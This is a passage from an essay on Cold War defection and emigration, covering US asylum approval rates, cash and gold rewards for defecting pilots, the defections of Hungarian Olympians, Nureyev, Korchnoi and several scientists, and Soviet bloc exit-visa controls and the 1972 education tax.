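US officials approved Nicaraguans at a lower rate than Poles, even though Nicaragua's Sandinista government was Marxist and the Reagan administration was arming rebels against it. Fleeing a left-wing enemy was therefore not enough to secure equal treatment. One likely reason is the number of Nicaraguans who might come. Five times as many Nicaraguans as Poles applied, and many more lived within reach of the United States. Officials had also just seen 125,000 Cubans arrive quickly. By early 1989, officials often classed Nicaraguans as economic refugees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Refugee Policy Still Keeps Out 99% of the Oppressed*.

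Iran complicates the same rule because its government was Islamic and hostile to both communism and the United States. Religion explains much of the high approval rate. More than half of the Iranians said they feared religious persecution, which was well known to occur in Iran, and many brought baptismal certificates or letters from clergy. Officials approved 87% of these claims. The GAO's totals imply that they approved roughly a third of the other Iranian claims, still well above the rates for El Salvador and Nicaragua.

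Washington's relations with a government seem to have mattered more than whether that government was communist. El Salvador's government was an ally, and in 1981 the Reagan administration was asking Congress for military aid to it, which meant arguing that its human rights record was acceptable. That April Senator Edward Kennedy asked the State Department to recommend that Salvadorans be allowed to stay until the violence eased. The department refused, saying conditions were not yet as bad as they had been in Nicaragua, Lebanon or Uganda when it recommended the same for their citizens. In September a UN refugee mission found that the flight of Salvadorans was directly connected with the fighting. In December the Polish government imposed martial law, and the United States let Poles stay whether or not they qualified for asylum.

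Four countries are too few to separate the effects of hostility, numbers and the strength of the claims. But large numbers did make it harder for the United States to take in even Soviet citizens, whom it had for years pressed Moscow to let emigrate. Under Mikhail Gorbachev more were allowed to leave, and 20,421 came to the United States as refugees in the 1988 fiscal year. By the end of January 1989, 16,616 people who had applied at the American embassy in Moscow were still waiting for an interview. "We're a victim of our own success," said Delia Combs, an assistant commissioner of the immigration service, explaining that the service lacked the money to process and support them all.

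## What did governments pay pilots and spies who changed sides?

Most people who fled communism had to persuade a foreign official to let them in, but several governments promised in advance to accept military pilots who brought their aircraft, and advertised what they would pay. These advertised payments give some idea of what the governments wanted from defectors, whatever reasons they gave for welcoming them.

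### Operation Moolah

The MiG-15, a Soviet-built jet fighter, appeared over Korea in November 1950. It climbed faster than any American fighter, and within a year it had forced American bombers to fly only at night. In April 1953, while the dispute over prisoners was still delaying an armistice, the UN commander, General Mark Clark, offered $50,000 to any pilot who delivered a modern combat jet in flying condition to South Korea. The first to do so would get another $50,000, for a total worth about $1.2 million today. Friedman reports in *Operation Moolah* that two bombers dropped more than a million leaflets along the Chinese border on the night of 26 April, and that fourteen radio stations broadcast the offer.

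Nobody took up the offer during the war, and Clark's head of psychological warfare had not expected anyone to. A British paper of 1958 that Friedman reproduces describes it as mainly an attempt to make communist commanders distrust their pilots and ground some good ones. American planners had hoped in 1948 that defections would have the same effect on the Soviet elite. The unit that printed the leaflets claimed success because the MiGs stayed on the ground for eight days after the offer. They then flew 21% fewer sorties in May and June than in the previous sixty days. But Friedman concedes that bad weather may have kept them grounded for those eight days. American pilots shot down far more MiGs in May and June, but they had also begun attacking them during takeoff and landing at their bases in China.

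On 21 September 1953, eight weeks after the armistice, a North Korean lieutenant named No Kum-sok flew his MiG-15 from an airfield near Pyongyang to the American base at Kimpo, outside Seoul. No always said he had never heard of the reward. He told Friedman that no leaflets had fallen at his base, that touching the barracks radio dial was forbidden, and that he did not know what a dollar could buy. An editors' note to Cutler (1953), in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs*, states that the pilot asked for the reward when he landed. SOFREP's *Kenneth Rowe, N. Korean Pilot Who Fought for Freedom, Dies at 90* reports that his interrogators also doubted that he was unaware of it. American officials wanted him to say that money had played no part, but he was still saying so decades after he had collected the reward, and the National Museum of the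 U.S. Air Force's *Korean War* page accepts his account.

### How No got his money

President Eisenhower thought the country's honour required it to pay, but he wanted to cancel the offer and give the aircraft back. In a private letter, *The President to the Under Secretary of State (Smith)* (1953), he wrote that the MiG was "no longer of any great interest to us" and that few pilots would follow No, because communist governments punished defectors' families. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep the offer open so that Soviet commanders would never know which pilots to trust. Eisenhower won, and on 23 September the Joint Chiefs ordered Clark to withdraw the offer and to tell the MiG's "rightful owner" that it could have the aircraft back, but nobody claimed it.

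State Department officials had decided that paying for aircraft was bad psychological warfare because it undercut the idea that pilots defected out of conviction. In *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953), Walter Bedell Smith proposed trying to persuade No to refuse the money on principle. An anti-communist committee would then spend the same amount on his education and future. John Allison, the ambassador in Tokyo, replied in *The Ambassador in Japan (Allison) to the Department of State* (1953) that reporters would find out about any such pressure, and that a secret payment "would make us look ridiculous".

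No Kum-sok received the full $100,000, but slowly. He posed with a dummy cheque on Okinawa to quiet rumours that Washington would not pay. According to the journalist Blaine Harden, whom Friedman quotes, a Washington banker showed No the papers for a trust fund in May 1954. It would give him $5,000 at once and $250 a month, but he could not touch the capital because officials feared he would squander it. No had never heard of a trust fund and took two days to agree to sign.

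The Air Force already had parts of several MiGs, but this was the first it could fly. Test pilots spent eleven days with it on Okinawa, according to *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15*. They confirmed it climbed faster than the American F-86 and could operate above 50,000 feet, but found that it became very hard to control near the speed of sound. No had warned them that it might not recover from a spin. The results helped shape American tactics, although the Soviet air force was already replacing the MiG-15 with the MiG-17. No himself may have been as valuable as his aircraft. Intelligence officers questioned him for close to six hours a day, five days a week, for nearly seven months. A North Korean flight instructor who defected two years later reported that the authorities had executed five of No's comrades and commanders.

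### American law for useful defectors

The United States admitted spies and officials more quietly. Under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, the director of the CIA, the attorney general and the commissioner of immigration could together grant a foreigner permanent residence, even if the immigration laws barred him, if they agreed that his admission served national security or was essential to the country's intelligence work. The limit was one hundred people a year, including the defectors' immediate families. A Soviet intelligence officer could therefore settle in the United States although he was a communist, and nobody had to decide whether he faced persecution. The act also let the director account for confidential spending with only his own certificate, so the CIA could support a defector without publishing the amount. The secrecy, small numbers and case-by-case selection are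 consistent with a government that wanted information.

Some defections were too conspicuous to keep secret. On 6 September 1976 Lieutenant Viktor Belenko of the Soviet Air Defence Forces flew a MiG-25 from near Vladivostok to Hakodate in northern Japan, bringing the pilot's manual with him. Western analysts knew that the MiG-25 was extremely fast and had very large wings, and they feared that it could also outmanoeuvre their own fighters. Japanese and American specialists took the plane apart and found vacuum tubes in its electronics and an airframe made mostly of steel, where they had expected titanium. The airframe was so heavy that it needed large wings to lift it. The MiG-25 was an interceptor designed to chase high-flying targets in a nearly straight line, and it would have done badly in a dogfight.

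President Ford gave Belenko asylum, and the US government set up a trust fund for him and employed him as a consultant. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, called the chance to examine his aircraft an "intelligence bonanza". Japan sent it back in pieces, with some parts missing, and Soviet engineers had to fit later versions with a new radar because the Americans now understood the old one. The Americans would have learned just as much from the aircraft if Belenko had come for the money, or if nobody had heard his story.

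### Gold across the Taiwan Strait

China and Taiwan each tried to buy pilots from the other's air force. In a speech on 10 October 1957, Chiang Kai-shek promised political rights and money to people who defected from the mainland, and his government later set rewards in gold by type of aircraft. Beijing also offered gold by type of aircraft. Its radio broadcast the PLA Fukien Front Headquarters' *Notice to Air Force Personnel* (1978) to Taiwan that February, with compass bearings to suitable airfields. The notice gives the rewards in taels, a Chinese unit with several different weights. The dollar values below are minimums because they are based on the lightest tael, about one troy ounce, at a gold price of $178 an ounce.

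| Aircraft | Type | Taels of gold | Minimum value in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-5E | Modern fighter | 7,000 | $1,250,000 |
| F-5A, F-104, RF-104E | Older fighters and a reconnaissance version | 6,000 | $1,070,000 |
| F-100 | Fighter-bomber from the 1950s | 5,000 | $890,000 |
| C-119, C-54 | Large transports | 1,800 | $320,000 |
| T-33 | Jet trainer | 1,200 | $215,000 |
| C-46 | Wartime transport | 1,000 | $180,000 |
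| C-47 | Wartime transport | 700 | $125,000 |
| Piston-engined trainers | Basic trainers | 200 | $36,000 |

In August 1981 Major Huang Chih-chen of Taiwan's air force flew an F-5 to the mainland after forcing the other pilot to parachute out. Beijing gave him 650,000 yuan, or nearly $400,000, and made him deputy commandant of an aviation academy, according to The EurAsian Times. At world market prices, a reward of 7,000 taels of gold would by then have been worth more than $2 million. Beijing had either cut the reward or converted the gold into yuan at a much lower price that it set itself.

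Taiwan's rewards to mainland pilots were at first small in dollars but grew enormously:

| Year of flight | Pilot | Aircraft | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Unidentified, killed on arrival | MiG-15, wrecked | 1,000 taels, about $42,500 |
| 1962 | Liu Cheng-sze | MiG-15 | 1,000 ounces, about $35,000 |
| 1977 | Fan Yuan-yen | MiG-19 | 4,000 ounces, about $600,000 |
| 1982 | Wu Jung-ken | MiG-19, left in South Korea | NT$85 million, about $2.1 million |
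| 1983 | Wang Hsueh-cheng | MiG-17 | 3,000 taels, about $1.2 million |
| 1987 | Liu Chih-yuan | MiG-19 | About $2 million in gold |

The figures for 1960 and 1982 come from two Taipei Times articles, a review of a book by the historian Andrew Morris and a 2001 court report. The other figures come from press reports of the time and the Taiwan Review, a Taiwanese government magazine.

Beijing and Taipei disagreed about how many people had defected to the Communist side. In 1988 Beijing counted 101 air force officers in 43 aircraft since the late 1940s. The Taipei Times (2002) quotes Taiwan's defence minister as acknowledging only 20 military defections between 1949 and 1989, 17 of them from the air force. Beijing's count probably included flights made during the civil war. Most of the defections Taiwan acknowledged took place by 1956, when neither side was rich. *‘Free China’ in History* (Morris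 2025) describes 16 defections to Taiwan by pilots and hijackers between 1960 and 1989.

### Heroes' welcomes

Taiwan called these pilots "anti-communist righteous warriors", a title its government had first given to the Chinese prisoners from Korea. A week after Liu Cheng-sze landed in March 1962, half a million people lined the streets of Taipei to see him pass in a jeep. According to Taiwan Review's *Fifteen Minutes to Freedom* (1962), people threw him gifts, one of which was a live rooster, because he had said that cocks no longer crowed on the mainland. When Fan arrived in 1977, all three television networks broadcast his press conference in full, and students taking the senior high school entrance exam were asked to write an essay on what his defection meant.

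Government spokesmen openly described the flights as evidence of a right to rule. In 1983 James Soong presented another pilot, Sun Tien-chin, to reporters and told them that Taiwan was small in territory but that "in terms of mandate, we are big" (Taiwan Review, *Betting your life!*, 1983). Much of this was for the public at home. The flight of January 1960 came while opponents were criticizing Chiang for seeking a third term they called unconstitutional, and while a dissident journal was questioning whether his government would ever retake the mainland. Morris found that people in Taiwan took the later defections as signs that it would.

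### What the prices show

Beijing offered 35 times as much for an F-5E as for a basic trainer, and Taiwan also paid more for better aircraft. These higher rewards could reflect a desire for technical intelligence or for a weaker enemy air force. They could equally reflect a desire for propaganda, since air forces tend to give their newest fighters to the pilots they trust most, and a trusted pilot's defection makes a better story.

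Payments for aircraft with little or no military value are easier to interpret. Beijing's air force already flew Soviet-built versions of the C-47, a 1930s design, so it had almost nothing to learn from another one. Taiwan promised gold to the family of a dead pilot whose MiG-15 had been wrecked. It also paid Wu and Sun, although both had landed in South Korea, which kept their aircraft. Fan delivered his MiG-19 to Taiwan, but it was about eighteen years old. Taiwan Review's *Another flight to freedom* (1977) acknowledges that he brought a boost in morale "rather than major military secrets", and that the defence ministry saw no need to question him in detail.

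A government that wants to study an aircraft should also pay less for the second one than for the first. Clark's offer fell by half after the first jet, but Taiwan's rewards for MiG-19s did not fall. The rewards in 1977, 1982 and 1987 were each worth roughly 4,000 to 5,000 ounces of gold at the prices of the time.

In 1983 a Taiwanese economist defended the reward for Wang's MiG-17 by calculating that the aircraft was worth more than twice that amount. But he seems to have used the price of a new one, and Taiwan had no spare parts for it. Most of Taiwan's payments make much more sense as spending on publicity than as spending on intelligence. Beijing's scale of rewards is more ambiguous, because it offered very large sums only for fighters.

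### Did the money bring them, and did it spoil the message?

Taiwan's rewards probably influenced some pilots. Many who flew there acknowledged that leaflets and broadcasts had encouraged them, and the Taipei Times review of Morris's book finds it hard to believe that they had missed the prominent offers of gold. Huang, who went the other way, was heavily in debt. But Liu Cheng-sze said the decisive factor was learning from a secret circular that another pilot had reached Taiwan, which meant that escape was possible. Although the rewards had become enormous by local standards, only thirteen pilots had fled China between 1960 and late 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Pilot Defects to Taiwan With MIG; 13th to Flee Since ’60*. Money may have persuaded men who already wanted to leave, but it could not overcome surveillance and the fear of what would happen to their families.

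Rewards made each flight weaker evidence against the regime the pilot had left. In the rule for deciding to leave, a reward adds to the income gain *G*. A reward of 140 on top of a wage gain of 20 makes *G* 160, so a pilot facing a cost of 150 would leave even if he thought the two governments equally good.

Pilots had to keep denying that they had come for the gold. "I came here for freedom, not for money," said Liu Cheng-sze in 1962. Liu Chih-yuan used almost the same words in 1987, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese MIG Pilot Defects*. Every mainland pilot who had reached Taiwan by late 1983 had said something similar, and none had turned down the reward. That year Taiwanese legislators asked whether the payments were obscuring the pilots' desire for freedom, but the government kept the rewards. It could reasonably argue that a pilot who risked his life and lost his family deserved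 some compensation, and that breaking its promise would deter other pilots from defecting.

The defectors hailed as heroes did more damage through their later conduct. Six people who hijacked a Chinese airliner in 1983 received NT$17 million each. Two of them spent the money, then kidnapped and murdered a hospital executive's son in 1991, and Taiwan executed them ten years later. Li Hsien-pin, who defected to Taiwan aboard a bomber in 1965 and received 3,500 ounces of gold, returned to China in 1991, where a court sentenced him to fifteen years for treason. A kindergarten teacher told the Taipei Times that she felt "cheated" and that a normal life in Taiwan should have been reward enough.

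Taiwan ended the payments in 1988, when the largest had reached $4.5 million and the average income there was under $6,500 a year. Beijing abolished its own rewards that September, saying that it wanted a more peaceful climate for relations with Taiwan, as Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported. Major Lin Hsien-shun of Taiwan's air force still flew to the mainland in 1989, and investigators found that he had serious family problems. However, The War Zone's *Taiwanese Pilot Planned CH-47 Defection To China* describes a much later Chinese offer of $15 million for a helicopter.

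## What did each side gain when dancers, athletes, chess players and scientists defected?

Many of the athletes, dancers and chess players who defected were already famous, but unlike the pilots whom Taiwan paid in gold, they brought no aircraft or military secrets. Communist governments had sent them abroad to show what their system could produce. Hungary, with fewer than ten million people, won more medals at the 1952 Olympics than any country except the United States and the Soviet Union. If a Hungarian champion then chose to live in the West, those medals became an embarrassment to the government.

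Champions who fled also gave up an unusually good life at home. Hungary gave its best athletes nominal jobs that left them free to train, full health care, lump sums for Olympic medals, and a way past the queues for consumer goods and flats (Mellis, 2021, *History of change in Olympic athletes’ protests*). The *New York Times* made a similar point about Hungary's Olympic defectors in December 1956, calling their flight more impressive because it was "completely rational" (quoted in Rider, 2011, *The Olympic Games and the Secret Cold War*).

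### The Hungarian team in Melbourne

The Hungarian team left Budapest for the Melbourne Olympics on 30 October 1956, when the uprising against Soviet control seemed to have succeeded. When the athletes reached Australia, they learned that Soviet troops had crushed the uprising, and many wondered whether to go home.

On 11 November Count Anthony Szápáry, a Hungarian exile in New York who headed an émigré sports federation, asked an editor at *Sports Illustrated* to help bring defecting athletes to the United States. The request reached C. D. Jackson, a vice president of the magazine's parent company, Time Inc., who had been President Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare. Jackson began lobbying the State Department. The federation's secretary, George Telegdy, flew to Melbourne with help from Radio Free Europe, a station that the CIA secretly funded, and received athletes at a suburban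 house. The magazine's reporters sent coded cables to New York about a football tour, in which "one full team" meant thirty defectors, according to *Sports Illustrated*'s *The Revolution Games* (2012).

Melbourne's Hungarian community offered the athletes money, jobs and places to stay. Telegdy worried that if they accepted, "the tremendous propaganda value they represent" would be lost. They would have been just as safe from the Hungarian police in Australia, so he evidently wanted to get them in front of an American audience.

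American officials were less eager. Tracy Voorhees, who ran the government's Hungarian refugee programme, thought the athletes needed help much less than the refugees crowding into Austria. Jackson kept pressing, and on 18 December the government agreed to admit the athletes on parole. Thirty-four Hungarians and four Romanians landed in San Francisco on Christmas Eve.

That month Sports Illustrated's *Down a Road Called Liberty* (1956) told readers that the athletes had faced no propaganda and "had no contact with any U.S. official". Rider, who worked from Jackson's and Szápáry's papers, calls this "a little disingenuous" because the article mentioned neither Jackson nor the émigré federation. But the article admitted that the magazine's offer of transport, a tour and help with settling had "powerfully influenced" many decisions.

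From January to March 1957 the athletes toured the country in two groups, giving 95 performances in 59 places. They fenced, swam and did gymnastics, met Eisenhower, and raised money for refugees. Richard Neale, who ran the tour, told sports editors in a letter that it had "the active support of the State Department and CIA", and asked them not to print this. Some members of Congress suspected that the 38,000 Hungarian refugees included communists, and healthy, famous athletes helped the government persuade Americans to accept them. Time Inc. spent $35,000 on the operation, including resettlement.

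Accounts differ on how many people stayed away from Hungary. The magazine expected about 55 in December 1956. Its 2012 history counts 34 who went to the United States and at least a dozen who went elsewhere, and Vice puts the total at 48. Mellis describes the defectors as a quarter of the team, while Athletes Behaving Badly's *1956*, a page from an online history of Hungarian sport, says about a third. Much of this disagreement may come from what each writer counts as the team. Rider reports around 140 athletes and 34 officials, so 48 people would be 28% of the delegation or 34% of the athletes, though the second figure is slightly too high because some of the 48 were coaches or officials.

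### The champions who went home

In April 1957, Sports Illustrated's *Across a Free Land* reported that one member of the tour had gone back to Hungary. Rider cites a newspaper headline from that February that already reported two going home. According to the magazine's 2012 history, eight eventually returned, nearly a quarter of the Hungarians it had brought over.

The 1956 Hungarian Olympians who defected and later went home did so mostly for personal reasons. The water polo goalkeeper László Jeney learned that his wife was pregnant, and his teammate György Kárpáti was engaged to a beauty queen in Budapest. Two fencing champions, Lídia Dömölky and József Sákovics, could find work only as a draftswoman and a car mechanic. Dömölky later said she missed her mother and felt "so empty not competing", according to Sports Illustrated's *What became of 1956 Hungarian Olympians?*. Olympic rules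 barred the defectors from competing for the United States in 1960. Dömölky and Kárpáti both won gold for Hungary in 1964.

The Hungarian government benefited when champions came home. Kárpáti said that he and Jeney were well received because the return of gold medallists was "good propaganda". When the running coach Mihály Iglói and his best athlete, László Tábori, talked of returning in late 1957, Jackson wrote that it would be "a tremendous prize for the Communist regime". Tábori was working in a shoe factory at the time and Iglói was doing manual labour. Jackson helped arrange places for them at an athletic club in California and asked Allen Dulles at the CIA for $5,000 towards the cost. The money arrived that summer. The Free Europe Committee, the body behind Radio Free Europe, later gave the club another $10,000.

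Jackson also hoped Iglói could train Americans to beat Soviet runners at the 1960 Olympics. Iglói later coached Jim Beatty, the first man to run an indoor mile in under four minutes. Three of the defectors competed for the United States in 1964, and one, the coxswain Róbert Zimonyi, won gold. But most gave up competing, at least at the highest level, because they had to earn a living. Hungary therefore lost more sporting talent than the United States gained.

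Defections could bring less valuable publicity when they were repeated. Telegdy wanted to repeat the Melbourne operation at the 1960 Rome Olympics, but Andre Laguerre, who had arranged the Melbourne defections for *Sports Illustrated*, refused to take the lead again, writing that new defections "would not be anything like the story for us they were last time".

### Rudolf Nureyev and the KGB

In June 1961 the Kirov Ballet of Leningrad was performing in Paris. Its 23-year-old star, Rudolf Nureyev, amazed the critics and broke the rules by socializing with foreigners. On 16 June, as the company waited at Le Bourget airport to fly to London for a season there, officials told him he was going to Moscow instead, to dance at the Kremlin. When he refused, they said his mother was seriously ill. A friend alerted the French police, and he ran to them for protection.

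Rudolf Nureyev does not seem to have planned his defection, though many people assumed he had. *Revealed* (Goodchild, 1998) reported that his biographer Diane Solway obtained Communist Party files in the 1990s showing that the KGB had ordered the Kirov to send him home nearly two weeks before he defected. The Kirov's directors and the Soviet embassy ignored two such orders because he was impressing audiences so much. The KGB finally got its way at the airport, but the company's flight to London left two hours before his flight to Moscow, which gave him time to appeal for help.

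The files can't prove what Nureyev intended, but friends told Solway that he had meant to go back after the tour. A 1961 British Foreign Office file, described in The National Archives' *The White Crow*, supports them. Victor Hochhauser, who was promoting the London season, told an official that Nureyev apparently had no interest in politics and had not intended to seek asylum, but Hochhauser had been talking to Kirov managers and Soviet diplomats, who were keen to blame the security men. Still, the accounts agree that Nureyev acted only when he thought he would never be allowed abroad again, so the KGB's attempt to prevent his defection seems to have caused it.

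Western governments had not recruited Nureyev and did not know what to do with him. A Foreign Office official assumed he was "of no use or interest to us as a defector", might be an embarrassment, and would perhaps "bolt back". In 1964 the FBI investigated whether he was a Soviet spy, after someone found a cryptic note addressed to him in a Californian hotel room. The bureau found nothing against him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nureyev Was Subject of FBI Spy Probe*.

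Within a week of Rudolf Nureyev's defection, a French company had hired him to dance *The Sleeping Beauty*, in the role he had been due to perform with the Kirov in London. The West gained one of the century's great dancers, and newspapers got a "leap to freedom" story that governments had done almost nothing to arrange.

### Viktor Korchnoi and the world chess title

The chess grandmaster Viktor Korchnoi planned his escape. According to Schulz (2026) in *Fifty years ago*, Korchnoi lost a match in 1974 to a younger Soviet player, Anatoly Karpov, and felt that Soviet officials and the press had treated him unfairly. Karpov became world champion the next year when the American champion, Bobby Fischer, failed to appear. Korchnoi criticised the authorities in an interview, and for a time they stopped him from playing abroad. Once he could travel again, he took books, letters and photographs out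 of the country a few at a time. He did not tell his wife, Bella, or his son, Igor, about his plan.

In July 1976 Korchnoi shared first place at a tournament in Amsterdam. At the closing ceremony he asked the other winner, the English player Anthony Miles, how to write "political asylum" in English. Dutch friends hid him while Soviet officials searched for him. The Dutch authorities let him stay but refused him asylum, so they did not officially recognize him as a political refugee. He later settled in Switzerland.

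TASS, the Soviet news agency, called Korchnoi vain and envious. Under pressure from the authorities, thirty-one Soviet players signed a letter condemning him, but the world-famous players Mikhail Botvinnik, David Bronstein and Boris Spassky did not. Players from the Soviet bloc then boycotted any tournament that included him. The Soviet Union could not boycott the world championship without giving up its place, and Korchnoi beat every Soviet opponent on the way to a title match with Karpov.

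A chess match produces a clear winner, whereas critics can disagree about which country has the better dancers. When Karpov played the defector Korchnoi at Baguio City in the Philippines in 1978, Moscow sent Karpov with expert advisers, security men led by a former KGB prosecutor, and a psychologist reputed to be a hypnotist. Time's *Checkmate in Baguio City* reports that the Soviet press avoided Korchnoi's name and preferred "that traitor" or "the challenger". The first to win six games would be champion. Karpov led 5–2, but Korchnoi won three more games to draw level, leaving the Soviet Union one game from losing the title to a defector. Karpov won the next decisive game and kept the title.

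Korchnoi's family suffered for his defection. The army called up his son, Igor, who refused to serve, tried to flee and went to prison. When Korchnoi challenged Karpov again at Merano, Italy, in 1981, the Soviet government was still refusing to let his wife and son leave. Karpov denied that this affected his opponent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Karpov begins chess fight and Kremlin gives 'cover'* (1981). Karpov won 6–2. Worry may have hurt Korchnoi's play, but he was also 50 and Karpov was 30. Korchnoi's wife and son left the Soviet Union in 1982.

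In 1983 Soviet officials forbade the rising star Garry Kasparov to travel to the United States for a qualifying match against Korchnoi, who won by default. They then ended their boycott of Korchnoi as part of a deal to get the match played after all. Kasparov won it and later became world champion.

### Scientists and secrets

Scientists could be valuable even if the public never heard of them. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist, had worked on nuclear reactors in Canada during the war and then at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. In early 1950 a British court jailed his colleague Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. That summer Pontecorvo took his wife and three sons on holiday to Italy, flew with them to Stockholm and Helsinki, and disappeared. The British government said he had had little recent contact with secret work.

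The physicist Bruno Pontecorvo defected to the Soviet Union in 1950, but Soviet officials did not present him to the press until 1955, when he said that he was doing peaceful research. If they had mainly wanted a symbol, they would have shown him off in 1950, when a leading Western scientist choosing communism would have been sensational news. The delay suggests that they cared more about what he knew, or about hiding how he had reached them. Nobody has proved that he was a spy. He did important work on neutrinos, which are very light subatomic particles, at the research centre in Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet authorities did not let him visit the West until 1978.

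Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. He had run an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and he told British intelligence that the network was developing biological weapons, including plague, in breach of a 1972 treaty. The British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders in private in 1990. They could have greatly embarrassed Moscow by publicising his account, but they were negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev and had reason not to weaken him. The public learned about Pasechnik only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

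Both men were more useful as sources of knowledge than as symbols, and both receiving governments kept quiet. Nureyev was more useful as a symbol, since he had no secrets to tell and his defection was famous within hours. Iglói fell between these cases, because his coaching methods had practical value, but only in a sport that governments had made into a political contest.

### Punishment and concessions

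Soviet officials attacked Nureyev's reputation, and a court sentenced him to prison in his absence. He could not see his mother again until she was dying. KGB escorts continued to travel with Soviet performers, but two more Kirov stars defected on tour, Natalia Makarova in London in 1970 and Mikhail Baryshnikov in Toronto in 1974.

Hungary had also relied on fear. In 1951 it executed the footballer Sándor Szűcs for trying to defect, which Mellis thinks was a message to Szűcs's teammates. Five years later, officials still pressured the athletes in Melbourne. The athletes received telegrams in relatives' names begging them to come home, many without the code words their families had agreed on in advance. But Gyula Hegyi, the country's top sports official, drank a toast with those thinking of leaving, apparently hoping they would come back if they left on good terms.

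Mellis argues that the defections changed how Hungary treated its athletes. Officials turned from coercion to persuasion and offered more privileges, such as permission to open a small business, to more people. She reports that they won back almost a fifth of the defectors and that very few athletes defected afterwards. Her earlier article, *From Defectors to Cooperators* (2019), adds that athletes learned from the defectors' experience that socialist Hungary often offered them a better career than the West did.

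The water polo champion Dezső Gyarmati benefited from the change. He and his wife, the swimmer Éva Székely, left Hungary after Melbourne and reached the United States on their own. They received no help from the American government and moved on to Italy. According to Athletes Behaving Badly's *Dezső Gyarmati*, he negotiated with the Hungarian authorities and returned in 1958. He got a one-year suspension but was back in the national team before the end of that year.

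Loyalty did not always earn such leniency. Gábor Benedek, a modern pentathlete, had helped lead a revolutionary committee in 1956 but went home from Melbourne. Officials forced him to retire and took away his privileges, according to Athletes Behaving Badly's *Case #3*. He defected to West Germany in 1969. Hungarian rule also became milder for everyone in the 1960s, so the athletes might have received some of these concessions even if nobody had defected. Mellis's explanation is still plausible, because the government wanted the athletes' victories to support its legitimacy and couldn't easily force them to win.

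### Did the defections change anyone's mind?

There is very little evidence that the defections changed what people believed. Neale's staff found nearly 800 press references to the Hungarian tour across 48 American states, but this count measures only publicity. Voorhees thanked the magazine for making Americans readier to accept refugees. He had run the refugee programme, so he had good reason to think so, but he offered no figures.

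*Sports Illustrated* wrote that the tour had "apparently been a sensation behind the Iron Curtain", based on letters from Budapest urging the athletes to return. The letters show that Hungarian officials wanted the athletes back, but not what ordinary Hungarians thought. For years, few people in Hungary wrote about the defections.

The athletes doubted the power of such messages. On New Year's Day 1957 a dozen of them had dinner at Jackson's house, and when he asked about Western broadcasts, they told him that Hungarians had lost faith in propaganda. The runner István Rózsavölgyi, who had agonised in Melbourne and then gone straight home, recalled that people in Hungary kept asking him, "Why the hell did you come back?" That is one man's memory, but it suggests that many Hungarians already thought so badly of their government that leaving seemed sensible to them.

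## How did communist states decide who could leave?

In the Soviet bloc, citizens who wanted to go abroad needed an *exit visa*, a permit from their own government. Governments granted visas to some people and refused others, a policy known as *selective emigration*, and they often punished people for applying. Few of the Hungarians who asked István Rózsavölgyi why he had come back could have left themselves. Governments' visa decisions are better evidence of whom they wanted to keep than their speeches are.

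### Permits, prisons and fences

The GDR's passport law of December 1957 made *Republikflucht* a crime carrying up to three years in prison, according to a collection of legal documents on the website Gvoon. Relatives who helped were also guilty. In one case from the collection, a court convicted a man as an accessory because he had helped carry his parents-in-law's luggage to the station when they fled in January 1958 and then cleared out their home. Between 1960 and 1989 the GDR imprisoned about 110,000 people for political crimes, and an estimated 40% to 75% of them faced charges that included trying to leave.

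After 1961 East Germany's border with the West became very hard to cross. German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* shows that 5,761 people got through the fortifications in 1962 but only 160 in 1985. It puts deaths at the Berlin Wall at fewer than 200 and deaths along the rest of the border with West Germany at around 1,100, depending on who is included. Yet it also shows that about 382,000 people moved west with permission between 1962 and 1988, twelve times as many as broke through the border.

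Soviet citizens applying to leave usually needed an invitation from a relative abroad. *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978* (1978), from the dissidents' underground bulletin Chronicle of Current Events, records how officials treated applicants. Bella Korchnaya, the wife of the defector Viktor Korchnoi, tried for over two months before the visa office would accept her application. It then ruled that her relatives in Israel were too distantly related. When she appealed, an official told her, "We can't boost his morale". Vladimir Tsurikov applied in 1974 and spent three months in a psychiatric hospital, where doctors told him that insulin injections would restore his "sense of patriotism".

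### The Soviet tax on diplomas

Soviet Jews had a better chance of leaving than most citizens because they could apply to join relatives in Israel. In 1971 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, relaxed the limits on their emigration to improve relations with the West. On 3 August 1972 his government decreed that emigrants must repay the cost of their higher education. Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter by a former *refusenik* (someone refused an exit visa), lists charges of 4,500 to 12,000 roubles for a degree and thousands more for graduate study. Young engineers earned 100 to 120 roubles a month, so the most expensive degree would have taken more than eight years' pay.

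The decrees taxing educated emigrants, which appear in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Full Texts of Visa Fee Laws*, applied only to people leaving for non-socialist countries. The tax looks much more like a way to keep trained people from going to the West than a way to recover the cost of their education, since a government seeking repayment would also have charged graduates who moved to Poland. Few trained people were leaving yet, however. The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* reports that only 2,840 of the roughly 25,500 people who received visas in 1972 had a higher education, although the tax may have held that number down in the last months of the year.

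US Senator Henry Jackson and Congressman Charles Vanik proposed an amendment to deny normal trade terms, known as most-favoured-nation status, to communist countries that restricted emigration. Jackson introduced it in the Senate on 16 March 1973 with the support of three-quarters of senators. Four days later, Brezhnev complained to the Politburo that officials were ignoring his instructions to let people leave without paying the emigration tax. "Either we'll make money from this business, or we implement the planned policy" towards the United States, he said. Yuri Andropov, who now headed the KGB, was among those who objected that repealing the tax would look like a concession to the Americans.

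Soviet leaders decided to keep the tax law but stop collecting the tax. When President Nixon asked whether they were repealing it, they answered that they had no need to, because the decree already allowed exemptions. His adviser Henry Kissinger called this "a face-saving formula", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. The Soviet government gave up the tax for trade and better relations, but took care not to appear to back down.

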